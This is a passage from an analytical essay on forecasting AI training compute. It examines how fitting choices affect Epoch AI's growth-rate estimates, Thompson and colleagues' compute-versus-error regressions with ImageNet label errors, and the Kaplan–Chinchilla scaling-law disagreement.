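|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 222.4 | 5.3× a year | 239.3 | 5.3× a year |
| With a bend | 201.5 | 4.2× a year | 201.4 | 3.3× a year |
| With a bend and a jump | 203.2 | 4.8× a year | 195.1 | 4.4× a year |

BICs are comparable only within a column, since the two columns use different models. Epoch AI prefers to leave out the AlphaGo programs and fit a bend in 2018, which gives recent growth of 4.2 times a year, with an interval from 3.6 to 4.9. That fit has a BIC 21 points below the straight line's. But adding a jump to it changes the growth rate to 4.8 times a year and raises the BIC by less than 2 points, which is insignificant on Lohn's scale.

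With the two outlier programs included, the main text of the analysis reports that training compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, based on a line with a bend but no jump. A line with a jump gives 4.4. Its BIC is 6 points lower, and a footnote lists it as the preferred fit. A forecaster gets 3.3 only by including the outliers and ruling out a jump, even though the jump improves the fit by BIC.

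Cross-validation makes the bend look less important than BIC does. When the AlphaGo programs are excluded, the bend reduces the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the jump raises it to 0.54. Cross-validation is also easier than forecasting, because the groups are random and the line is always fitted to some models of about the same age as each one it has to predict. Two lines can do equally well in cross-validation and still give very different forecasts for five years later.

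Lohn had also found a slowdown, around 2017, and the bent line's BIC was 32 points lower than the straight line's. He used Epoch AI's data, so his result isn't independent confirmation. He suspected that returns to extra compute were diminishing and that companies were becoming reluctant to spend more. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. If Lohn is right, growth could keep slowing as runs get more expensive, but the rate after 2018 is a reasonable guide to future growth if the early years were a one-off catch-up.

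### Deciding which models count

Epoch AI argues that the AlphaGo programs are poor examples of modern machine learning because most of their compute went into playing games to generate training data. That was a fair reason in 2024, but it is weaker now that language models also generate much of their own training data during reinforcement learning. A forecaster who excluded models for this reason today might have to leave out the reasoning models that most people want to forecast.

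Estimates of the outliers' compute have since fallen. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's later list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero, about 300 times less, and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master. On these figures, AlphaGo Zero used only a tenth as much compute as the record holder at the time, a Google translation system. Neither program is then an outlier, and the gap between 3.3 and 4.2 should mostly disappear in a new fit. The revision may come from leaving out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, since searching for moves in those games took far more computation than learning from them. If so, whether AlphaGo Zero is an outlier depends on whether those games count as training.

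The rule for choosing frontier models can matter as much as the shape of the fitted line. The 2022 rule counted a model as large-scale if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. On the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010, while the top-10 rule gives 5.3 times, and their intervals don't overlap. One likely reason is that adding small models to the database lowers the average, and the threshold with it, so less exceptional models qualify.

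Lohn used a third rule, which includes a model only if its training compute is at least 10 per cent of the previous record. This excludes small models but is very sensitive to a single large one. A record of 2 × 10²³ FLOP would exclude every later model below 2 × 10²² FLOP, even those that were large for their year.

Changing the top-10 cut hardly affects the straight-line growth rate. Epoch AI tried every cut from the top 5 to the top 20, and the rate stayed between 5.15 and 5.44. This is reassuring, but less so than sixteen independent results would be, because every cut includes the top 5.

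The fitted growth rate is highest for language models, at 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024. They started from a low base. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while an image-recognition model released a month earlier took almost 500 times as much. By mid-2020 the largest model of any kind was a language model, GPT-3. A group of models can grow faster than the frontier only until it catches up. For the top 10 language models, Epoch AI found that growth slowed around June 2020 to 5.0 times a year. The interval for that rate is 3.1 to 7.3, labelled 90 per cent in the text of the analysis and 80 per cent in its summary table.

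Growth rates for single companies look similar, at 5.3 times a year for OpenAI's top models, 4.9 for Google DeepMind's and 7.1 for Meta's. Epoch AI takes the agreement between its estimates as support for a general figure of 4 to 5 times a year. But many of the same models appear in several of the estimates, so an error in the figure for GPT-4 would affect every estimate that includes it. Estimates from very small samples are also imprecise. The rate for OpenAI's main GPT series alone is 10.9 times a year, but it is based on five models and has an interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

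### What the choices cost after five years

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending each frontier growth rate from there gives very different models in mid-2030:

| Growth rate | How the forecaster gets it | Growth in five years | Largest model in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× a year | Bend in 2018, AlphaGo programs kept | 390× | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 4.2× a year | Bend in 2018, AlphaGo programs left out | 1,300× | 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
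| 5.3× a year | Straight line since 2010 | 4,200× | 2.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The highest forecast is almost eleven times the lowest, although all three growth rates come from the same database and the same frontier rule. The intervals for single fits do not reflect this spread. The interval for the straight-line fit, 4.9 to 5.7 times per year, excludes both of the other rates. Extending the language-model rate of 9.5 times per year would give growth of about 77,000 times in five years, which shows how misleading a rate from a catch-up period can be.

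A forecaster can justify some of these choices before seeing any results. Someone forecasting the largest future models should fit frontier models, not all notable ones. A fixed top-10 rule doesn't depend on how the chart looks. Epoch AI began its language-model trend in June 2017, a date anyone could have chosen in advance, because researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, that month and because Epoch had little earlier data.

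Choices made after looking at the chart deserve more suspicion. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose the threshold of 0.76 to match, as they openly said. They also tested other thresholds, but the large models' training compute still grew by a factor of 2.0 to 2.2 a year. Separating these models from the rest mattered much more, because training compute across all models grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year over the same period, 2016 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in the distinction themselves.

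Using a program to find the best date for a bend in the trend is still a choice made after seeing the data, and so is dropping individual models because they distort the trend. Excluding every game-playing system would be easier to defend than excluding two of them. Analysts have the same freedom in choosing the start year. OpenAI's 2018 estimate, which covered 2012 to 2018, had compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year.

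The best protection is to write down the sample, start date, exclusions and types of curve before fitting anything. Forecasters who already know roughly what the data look like can't really do that, but they can still publish the growth rate under every reasonable combination of these choices, as Epoch AI largely did, and use the whole range in the forecast.

### The rate in late 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown 5 times a year since 2020, based on language models that were in the top 5 when released. Its summary of the findings gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which compounds to between about 1,000 and 7,800 times over five years. Starting in 2020 excludes most of the period when language models were catching up, but perhaps not all of it, because the 2024 analysis could only place the end of that period between April 2019 and December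 2021.

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier training compute grows by a factor of 4.8 a year, and release date explains 91 per cent of the variation. For all notable models, release date explains only 60 per cent. Some of this difference arises because the top-5 rule used to select frontier models excludes every model far below the trend line. A tight fit is therefore weak evidence that the growth rate is stable.

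The interval also leaves out models without compute figures. According to Epoch AI, compute for the top 5 has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5 times a year, growth from January 2020 would reach that level after 5.7 years, in autumn 2025. The November 2026 figure therefore seems to describe growth up to about when the leading companies stopped disclosing compute. Epoch AI's summary, with data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the trend had continued, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP should have appeared by then. Either growth at the top has paused or the larger runs are secret, and the published data don't show which.

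The same problem affects forecasts of how many large models there will be. Epoch AI projects from current trends that there will be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. As of September 2025, its list had three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. If most of the other models come from companies that publish nothing about their compute, the number on the list could fall well short of 30 even if the forecast is right.

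Company spending offers a rough check that doesn't depend on disclosed training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing every year, their total compute is growing by factors of about 6 and 4.5. Those figures fit a rate of 5 quite well, but they include compute used for experiments and for serving users. Final training runs take a minority of research and development compute spending (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*), so the largest runs could grow much faster or slower than the total.

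An interval of 4 to 6 times a year describes uncertainty about the average growth rate since 2020, not the chance that the rate will change. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and developers don't make up the difference with more chips, growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6, below the interval.

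## Estimating the compute a performance target needs from published papers

A growth trend predicts how much compute developers will use, but not how well their models will perform. To estimate the compute needed for a given error rate, a forecaster needs models with both a compute figure and a test score. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected data on such models from research papers and concluded that progress "along current lines" was becoming unaffordable. In 2022, Thompson and colleagues released a revised version with more papers, a better measure of compute and, for most targets, much lower forecasts. They defended using scattered results by arguing that one team's experiments miss other people's innovations. Gwern Branwen harshly criticized the 2020 version in a discussion on the Alignment Forum.

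### The papers and the compute figures

Thompson and colleagues chose benchmarks with definite right and wrong answers. On ImageNet, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and its top-1 error is the share of images where its first choice differs from the official label. On MS COCO, it finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. On SQuAD 1.1, it answers questions about Wikipedia passages, and on CoNLL 2003, it picks out names in news reports. The 2022 version of their paper leaves out generative models of language and audio, so it doesn't cover the chatbots that most compute forecasts are now about.

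For that version, Thompson and colleagues found 1,527 papers describing 785 models. Only 114 models came with enough hardware information to calculate training compute, and 91 with enough information about the network. Just 11 had both, all of them ImageNet models. The two measures are:

network operations = operations per pass × passes per epoch × epochs

hardware burden = chips × speed × time

An epoch is one run through the training data. Both measures add up pre-training, training and fine-tuning. Hardware burden doesn't account for utilisation, so it measures the most computation the chips could have done. If they ran at 30 to 50 per cent of full speed, it is two to three times too high. This error shifts the whole line without changing its slope, provided utilisation was similar for all models.

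The 2020 version also had a hardware measure, but its main ImageNet result used the number of operations in a single pass through the network, sometimes inferred from the number of parameters. That number doesn't depend on how long the model was trained, so the resulting exponent of about 9 can't be compared directly with an exponent for training compute. For example, if every tenfold increase in operations per pass had come with twice as many passes during training, total compute would have risen twentyfold, and the exponent for training compute would be 11.7 instead of 9.

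### From a slope to an exponent

The regression fits a straight line to logarithms:

log(1/error) = α + β × log(compute)

The compute exponent is 1 ÷ β. For 80 ImageNet models with network operations, the 2022 version reports a slope β of 0.082 and an exponent of 12.1, with a 95 per cent interval from 10.6 to 14.1. The line explains 71 per cent of the variation in log error. Halving the error takes 2^12.1, or about 4,400, times the compute, with a range of 1,600 to 17,600 times across the interval. The main text of the paper rounds the slope to 0.08, which raises the exponent to 12.5 and the compute increase to 5,800 times, almost a third more.

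A fit to only the most efficient tenth of models, by quantile regression, gave nearly the same exponent, 11.9. The hardware measure gave these results:

| Benchmark | Models | Slope | Exponent | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 104 | 0.093 | 10.8 | 9.5–12.3 | 0.70 |
| MS COCO | 20 | 0.062 | 16.0 | 13.0–21.3 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 12 | 0.096 | 10.5 | 8.3–14.3 | 0.87 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 12 | 0.027 | 37.2 | 20.4–200 | 0.43 |

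The CoNLL interval is so wide because the exponent is the reciprocal of a very small slope. Thompson and colleagues call that result preliminary.

Only 36 of the 104 models in the ImageNet fit had hardware data. For the other two-thirds or so, Thompson and colleagues estimated hardware burden from network operations, using a line fitted to the 11 models that had both figures. They used the same line for seven COCO models, although no COCO model had both figures to check it against. The exponents of 10.8 and 12.1 come largely from the same models, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

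Both exponents are far above the theoretical minimum of 4 that Thompson and colleagues derive. Statistical theory implies that halving a typical prediction error takes at least four times as much data. If the number of parameters has to grow in step with the data, training compute, which depends on the product of the two, rises at least 16-fold (2⁴). Thompson and colleagues treat the gap between 4 and the exponents they measured as a sign that much more efficient methods may be possible.

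### Cutting ImageNet error from 9 to 5 per cent

The best ImageNet model in the 2022 version, Google's CoCa, had an error of 9 per cent. Getting to 5 per cent means dividing the error by 1.8, so with the hardware-based exponent the compute must grow by

(9 ÷ 5)^10.8 = 1.8^10.8 ≈ 571

The published figure is 567, and the small difference comes from rounding the exponent. On the fitted line, a 9 per cent error corresponds to about 10²³ FLOP, so 5 per cent needs about 10²⁶. The increase would be about 1,200-fold with the network-operations exponent of 12.1 and about tenfold with the theoretical minimum of 4.

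Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to use these amounts of compute. They explained in both versions of the paper that the costs would be prohibitive and that researchers were working hard on efficiency. They meant to show how large the efficiency gains would have to be, so the absence of a 10²⁶-FLOP ImageNet model does not refute their projections. That much compute has since become feasible. Training Grok 4, a language model, took about five times as much in 2025.

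### What changed between the versions

The 2020 version gives its projections in gigaflops, or billions of operations, and the 2022 version gives them in single operations (FLOP). In FLOP, the projected compute for 5 per cent ImageNet error fell from 10²⁸ to 10²⁶ between the two versions, although the printed figures rise from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁶. All the figures below are in FLOP and use the power law, which Thompson and colleagues call the polynomial model.

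| Target error | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP, $10¹¹ | 10²⁶ FLOP, $10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1% | 10³⁷ FLOP, $10²⁰ | 10³³ FLOP, $10¹⁶ |
| MS COCO, 30% | 10³² FLOP, $10¹⁵ | 10²³ FLOP, $10⁶ |
| MS COCO, 10% | 10⁵³ FLOP, $10³⁶ | 10³¹ FLOP, $10¹⁴ |
| SQuAD 1.1, 2% | 10²⁴ FLOP, $10⁷ | 10²⁹ FLOP, $10¹² |
| CoNLL 2003, 2% | 10⁵² FLOP, $10³⁵ | 10³⁹ FLOP, $10²² |

Both versions imply a rate of roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so the dollar figures changed because the compute figures did. A proper cost estimate would need a much more complex conversion.

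Two changes contributed about equally to the drop in the ImageNet estimate. The 2020 version started from an error of 11.5 per cent and had a hardware-based exponent of about 14, so reaching 5 per cent took 2.3^14, or about 116,000, times the compute. Replacing 14 with 10.8 reduces that multiple to about 8,100, and starting from 9 per cent instead of 11.5 reduces it to 571. The change in exponent may be largely chance. Thompson and colleagues fitted the 2020 hardware line to only 13 ImageNet models, and its slope was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.02. The 2022 slope, 0.093, is just over one standard error away.

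The COCO forecast fell by nine orders of magnitude in two years, mostly because the slope changed. The 2020 slope was 0.02, based on 33 models, which implies an exponent of about 50. Cutting the error from 46.7 to 30 per cent would take about 4 billion times the compute with that exponent, but 1,200 times with the 2022 exponent of 16. If the 2020 line had been right, reaching even the 38.7 per cent error where the 2022 projection starts would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, rather than the 10²² in the 2022 version.

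That starting point is puzzling, because the best COCO score listed in the 2022 version is 63.3, an error of 36.7 per cent. The discrepancy matters little here. Reaching 30 per cent takes 59 times the compute from one starting point and 25 times from the other.

SQuAD is the only benchmark in the table where the forecast rose, but the two forecasts are for different targets. The 2020 regression used the F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the official one. The 2022 version counted only exact matches. The best error was 4.6 per cent by F1 and 9.4 per cent by exact match, so an error of 2 per cent was much further away in 2022.

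### The shape of the curve

With a power law, each halving of the error multiplies the compute by the same factor. Thompson and colleagues also made projections with an exponential model, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to 1/error. Their 2022 ImageNet figures imply that this amount is about 1.3. Cutting the error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises 1/error from 20 to 100, which would take about 62 tenfold increases in compute.

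| ImageNet error | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5% | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 1% | 10³³ FLOP | 10⁹² FLOP |

The exponential and power-law models give nearly the same compute estimate at 9 per cent, because there are data near that point. At 1 per cent, their estimates differ by 59 orders of magnitude. The fit doesn't show which is right, and Thompson and colleagues describe the two as roughly equivalent statistically. In the 2020 hardware regressions, the exponential model had the higher R² on ImageNet (0.48 against 0.45) and SQuAD (0.76 against 0.68), while the power law did slightly better on the other three benchmarks.

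Another curve gives a far more optimistic answer. As a check, Thompson and colleagues fitted the error itself, not its reciprocal, against log compute for the 80 ImageNet models with data on network operations. They call this form exponential too, but it behaves quite differently. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 3.3 percentage points of error, so going from 9 to 5 per cent takes only 16 times the compute. The line reaches zero error at about 10⁷ times the compute of AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep-learning boom, and then goes negative. Negative error is impossible, but the line could still describe the range where there are data. Its R² is 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the power law, though the two are only loosely comparable because the first is for variation in error and the second for variation in its logarithm.

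Cutting error from 9 to 5 per cent would therefore take about 16 times, several hundred to a thousand times, or a million times as much compute, depending on the curve. The interval of 9.5 to 12.3 around the hardware exponent covers only 270 to 1,400 times, because it assumes a power law. A forecaster can reasonably use such a fit for a target just beyond the best existing model, but the figures for 1 per cent error depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

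### Credit that belongs to better algorithms

Newer models tend to use both more compute and better algorithms. If the regression leaves out time, its estimate of compute's effect includes some of the improvement that came from better algorithms. This omitted-variable bias makes the slope too steep and the exponent too low.

When Thompson and colleagues added the year to the ImageNet regression, the slope on compute fell from 0.082 to 0.065, the exponent rose from 12.1 to 15.5, and R² rose from 0.71 to 0.82. With compute held fixed, log(1/error) increased by 0.022 a year, or 0.066 over three years. A tenfold increase in compute adds almost exactly the same amount, 0.065, so they conclude that three years of algorithmic progress are worth ten times the compute. That is a factor of about 2.2 a year, slower than the 3.5 that Whitfill and colleagues estimate in their work on AI agents.

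The two slopes are linked by a simple formula:

slope without time = slope with time + yearly gain × years per tenfold rise in compute

With the ImageNet figures, 0.082 = 0.065 + 0.022 × 0.77. In this sample, a model with ten times the compute was on average about nine months newer, and those nine months accounted for a fifth of its apparent advantage. In the 2020 version, adding the year left the slope at 0.11, evidently because newer models in that sample did not use many more operations per pass.

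Which exponent to use depends on the question. With algorithms fixed at their 2022 level, cutting the error from 9 to 5 per cent takes about 9,000 times as much compute (1.8^15.5). If algorithms keep improving at the fitted rate, that requirement falls tenfold every three years, to about 90 times after six years. The exponent of 12.1 assumes that every future tenfold increase in compute will again come with nine months of algorithmic progress, so it fits neither case exactly. That assumption fails if developers stop scaling up but keep improving their algorithms, or if they scale up much faster than before.

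The year is also a crude proxy for algorithmic progress because it reflects anything else that changed steadily, such as the growth of datasets. Thompson and colleagues suggested that algorithmic gains might matter less for the very best models, and that finding better algorithms might itself take more compute.

### Noise in the compute figures

Errors in the compute figures push the exponent the other way, because they flatten the line. If the errors are random and unrelated to the true values,

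fitted slope = true slope × S² ÷ (S² + N²)

where S is the standard deviation of true log compute and N is that of the errors. Suppose the true exponent is 10, so the slope is 0.1. If the models' compute has a spread of one order of magnitude and the errors have a spread of half an order, the slope is multiplied by 1 ÷ 1.25. It falls to 0.08, and the exponent rises to 12.5. Halving the error then appears to need 5,800 times the compute, when it really needs about 1,000. More data won't help, because the bias is the same with 80 models as with 8,000.

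Thompson and colleagues list several sources of such errors. Papers give training times only roughly and seldom report the number format. Some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, which alone can change a figure by a factor of two. Random errors around the line used to convert network operations into hardware figures do not flatten the slope in this way, but if the line itself is wrong, most of the ImageNet points share its error.

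Nobody knows how large the errors are in this dataset, but the published results give a limit. The scatter around the ImageNet line could come from errors in compute, real differences between models, or both. If it all came from errors in compute, the correct exponent would be R² ÷ β, the same value a forecaster would get by putting compute on the vertical axis. For network operations, that is 0.712 ÷ 0.082, or 8.7 instead of 12.1. For hardware burden, it is 7.5 instead of 10.8, which reduces the 567-fold increase to about 85-fold. Errors can't plausibly account for all the scatter, since models with the same compute do differ in quality. The true increase in hardware burden should therefore be between 85-fold and 567-fold, if the power law holds and we ignore the omission of time.

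Adding the year to the regression corrects one bias but worsens the other. The slope is then estimated only from differences in compute between models of the same age, which are smaller, while the errors are as large as before. In the example with a true exponent of 10, suppose that release dates account for half the variance in compute. The slope is multiplied by 0.5 ÷ 0.75, and the exponent comes out at 15. Some of the rise from 12.1 to 15.5 could therefore be due to noise, as could some of the progress attributed to algorithms. A forecaster who knows roughly how accurate the compute figures are can correct for this. Without that correction, 15.5 is more uncertain than its published interval of 13.3 to 18.5 indicates.

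### Wrong labels and the state of the benchmarks

The best ImageNet score hardly changed between 2022 and 2026. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes EVA-02 as the best performer on the benchmark. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) measured EVA-02's error on the original labels at 8.7 per cent, compared with CoCa's 9.0 per cent in 2022. Even that small gain may not be real, because the second paper left out images that show none of the 1,000 classes and treated near-identical classes, such as laptop and notebook computer, as one.

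This does not show that the target needs more compute than anyone has tried, because many of the labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which is normally used for testing. About 12 per cent of the original labels were incorrect, including those on the 3.8 per cent of images with no valid class. Another 31 per cent of images had a correct label but also showed objects from other classes, so a model could correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong.

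A perfect classifier would have an error of at least 12 per cent on ImageNet's original labels. To reach 5 per cent, a model has to reproduce more than half of the labelling mistakes. This is plausible because models trained on ImageNet learn from labels that people produced in the same way. In Kisel and colleagues' test on 625 of the classes, EVA-02 gave the original label for 5.8 per cent of the images even though annotators had rejected that label. These made up about three-fifths of the test images that had a wrong label and a valid alternative.

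A target of 5 per cent error on the original labels is nearly useless as a test of how well models recognise objects, and a 1 per cent target is useless. The 5 per cent target makes more sense on the corrected labels, where EVA-02's error is 8.6 per cent overall but only 3.1 per cent on single-label images where the old and new annotations agree. A 1 per cent target may be too strict even for the corrected labels, because when annotators rechecked difficult images on which their labels differed from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they accepted or added the model's answer about half the time.

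Changing the labels can matter as much as a large change in compute. Volkov and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, has an error of 27.5 per cent on the original labels and 22.4 per cent on the corrected ones. With an exponent of 10.8, reducing the error that much through compute alone would take about nine times as much of it. The correction makes almost no difference for EVA-02. A forecaster therefore can't convert the old curve to the new labels with one adjustment, and would have to score the models again and refit it. The curve also describes models built for this kind of task, which GPT-5.4 was not. If GPT-5.4 took about as much compute as other recent frontier models, the 2022 line would predict an error of about 5 per cent, far below either measured figure.

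Wrong labels also distort the exponent, because they put a floor under the error. Suppose they add a fixed 5 percentage points and the rest of the error follows a power law with an exponent of 4. To halve the measured error from 20 to 10 per cent, the rest must fall from 15 to 5, which takes 3⁴ = 81 times the compute and looks like an exponent of 6.3. Going from 10 to 7.5 per cent takes another 16 times as much compute and looks like an exponent of 9.6. No amount of compute gets the measured error below 5 per cent, but a power law fitted without a floor would still give a finite compute estimate for a target below that.

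SQuAD has a similar problem. The 2022 version puts human performance at 82.3 per cent exact matches, while the best model already scored 90.6. People usually miss the official answer by choosing slightly different words, so a model with 2 per cent error would mostly be better at guessing the annotators' wording.

The COCO target of 30 per cent error corresponds to an average precision of 70. Average precision depends on how closely a model's boxes must match the official ones, so subtracting it from 100 does not give an ordinary error rate. The best detector in a January 2026 comparison in *YOLO26* scores 59.9, or 78.2 if a loose match is enough. That comparison covers mostly models designed for speed, and its best score is below the 2022 record of 63.3, so it can't show how close the most accurate detectors have come to 70.

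## Using controlled scaling experiments

A controlled scaling study avoids most of the problems of a regression on published papers, because the researchers train every model with the same recipe. They fit a curve to many small runs and extend it to a larger model. Developers use such studies to plan training runs, and forecasters use the published ones to estimate how well a model trained with a given amount of compute will perform.

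### From small runs to a large one

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. For one of their three analyses, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. At a fixed budget, a larger model is trained on less text. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text, so the lowest loss was in between. Hoffmann and colleagues found the best model size for each budget and fitted a power law through the nine points. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and their other two analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

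Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the result on a much larger run. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, had used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. According to the fits, the best size for that much compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. This is good evidence that Gopher was too big for its compute, but two runs can't show that 70 billion was the best size. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, which may account for some of the gain.

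Forecasters mostly use the formula from the remaining analysis:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training data. The fit must estimate all five constants, E, A, B, α and β.

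### A prediction for 10²⁶ FLOP

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and redid it. With their constants, the formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 10¹² parameters on 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens, which takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

- Size term: 482.01 ÷ (10¹²)^0.3478 = 482.01 ÷ 14,900 = 0.0323
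- Data term: 2085.43 ÷ (1.67 × 10¹³)^0.3658 = 2085.43 ÷ 68,600 = 0.0304
- Predicted loss: 1.8172 + 0.0323 + 0.0304 = 1.880

The same formula gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, so 170 times the compute lowers the loss by 5 per cent. The drop is small because most of the loss is E, which more compute does not reduce. The part above E falls from 0.157 to 0.063, a factor of 2.5.

If the developer always divides compute in the best way, the loss above E falls as compute to the power αβ ÷ (α + β), or 0.178. The compute exponent is 1 ÷ 0.178 = 5.6, so halving that part of the loss takes about 49 times the compute. Fitting a power law to the two total losses without subtracting E would give an exponent of about 105. Wrong labels distort the ImageNet exponent in the same way.

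The predicted loss of 1.88 applies only to this kind of text, tokenized in this way, so it can't be compared with another laboratory's loss figures.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had run a similar study at OpenAI two years earlier, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. A 1,000-fold increase in compute shows how much the difference matters:

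| After 1,000 times the compute | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size | 155 times larger | 32 times larger |
| Training tokens | 6.5 times more | 32 times more |
| Tokens per parameter | 24 times fewer | Unchanged |

The model sizes recommended by the two studies differ by a factor of 4.9. In the years between the studies, developers mostly made their models bigger and kept training them on about 300 billion tokens.

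Suppose a developer starts from the best split at 10²³ FLOP and scales up to 10²⁶ using Kaplan's exponents. According to the corrected formula, a well-divided run could reach the same loss with a little under half the compute. A fivefold error in model size therefore becomes roughly a twofold error in the compute needed. That is small for a long-range forecast, but it still means the developer wastes about half the compute in a very large run.

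Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the gap by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the method step by step. They analysed over 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. On one of the collections, RefinedWeb, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

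| Change | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.88. They later lowered it to 0.73 to account for an unsuitable batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update).

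The errors that mattered most affected small models more than large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line. One was leaving out the compute used by a language model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for every possible next token. This understated compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Another was the length of warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so some small models reached their best amount of training before warmup ended. The fixed batch size also left small models with only a few hundred updates.

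Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the gap on learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate later in training, but decay turned out to account for little of it.

The R² column shows that a scaling law can fit its data closely and still be wrong. Kaplan's method gave an R² of 0.999 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.82 to 0.85, far from the 0.5 that the corrected method gave on the same text. The interval measured only random scatter, so it did not capture an error that came from the method and affected every run.

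Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for models in Kaplan's size range. Like Kaplan, they then left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the model can process, and they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. When they actually trained five tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

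Pearce and Song therefore attribute nearly the whole gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues also needed to correct the warmup and the optimiser settings. This may be partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted figure of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began near the unadjusted 0.88. Both teams agree that counting mattered and that learning-rate decay was not the main cause.

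A counting error does much less harm when it is the same percentage for every model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares the parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues reported with those from a standard formula. For eight of the smaller models, the reported counts are 5 to 7 per cent higher. Multiplying every parameter count N by nearly the same number changes the constant A but hardly affects the exponent.

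### The errors in the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish their data as a table, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from a chart in the Hoffmann paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and the loss from its colour. They dropped five outliers and fitted the formula to the other 240. Their constants differed from the published ones by far more than chance could explain.

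The published formula also contradicted the rest of the study. It implied that a model with Chinchilla's compute should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, a ratio their other two analyses supported. The refitted formula gives about 20.

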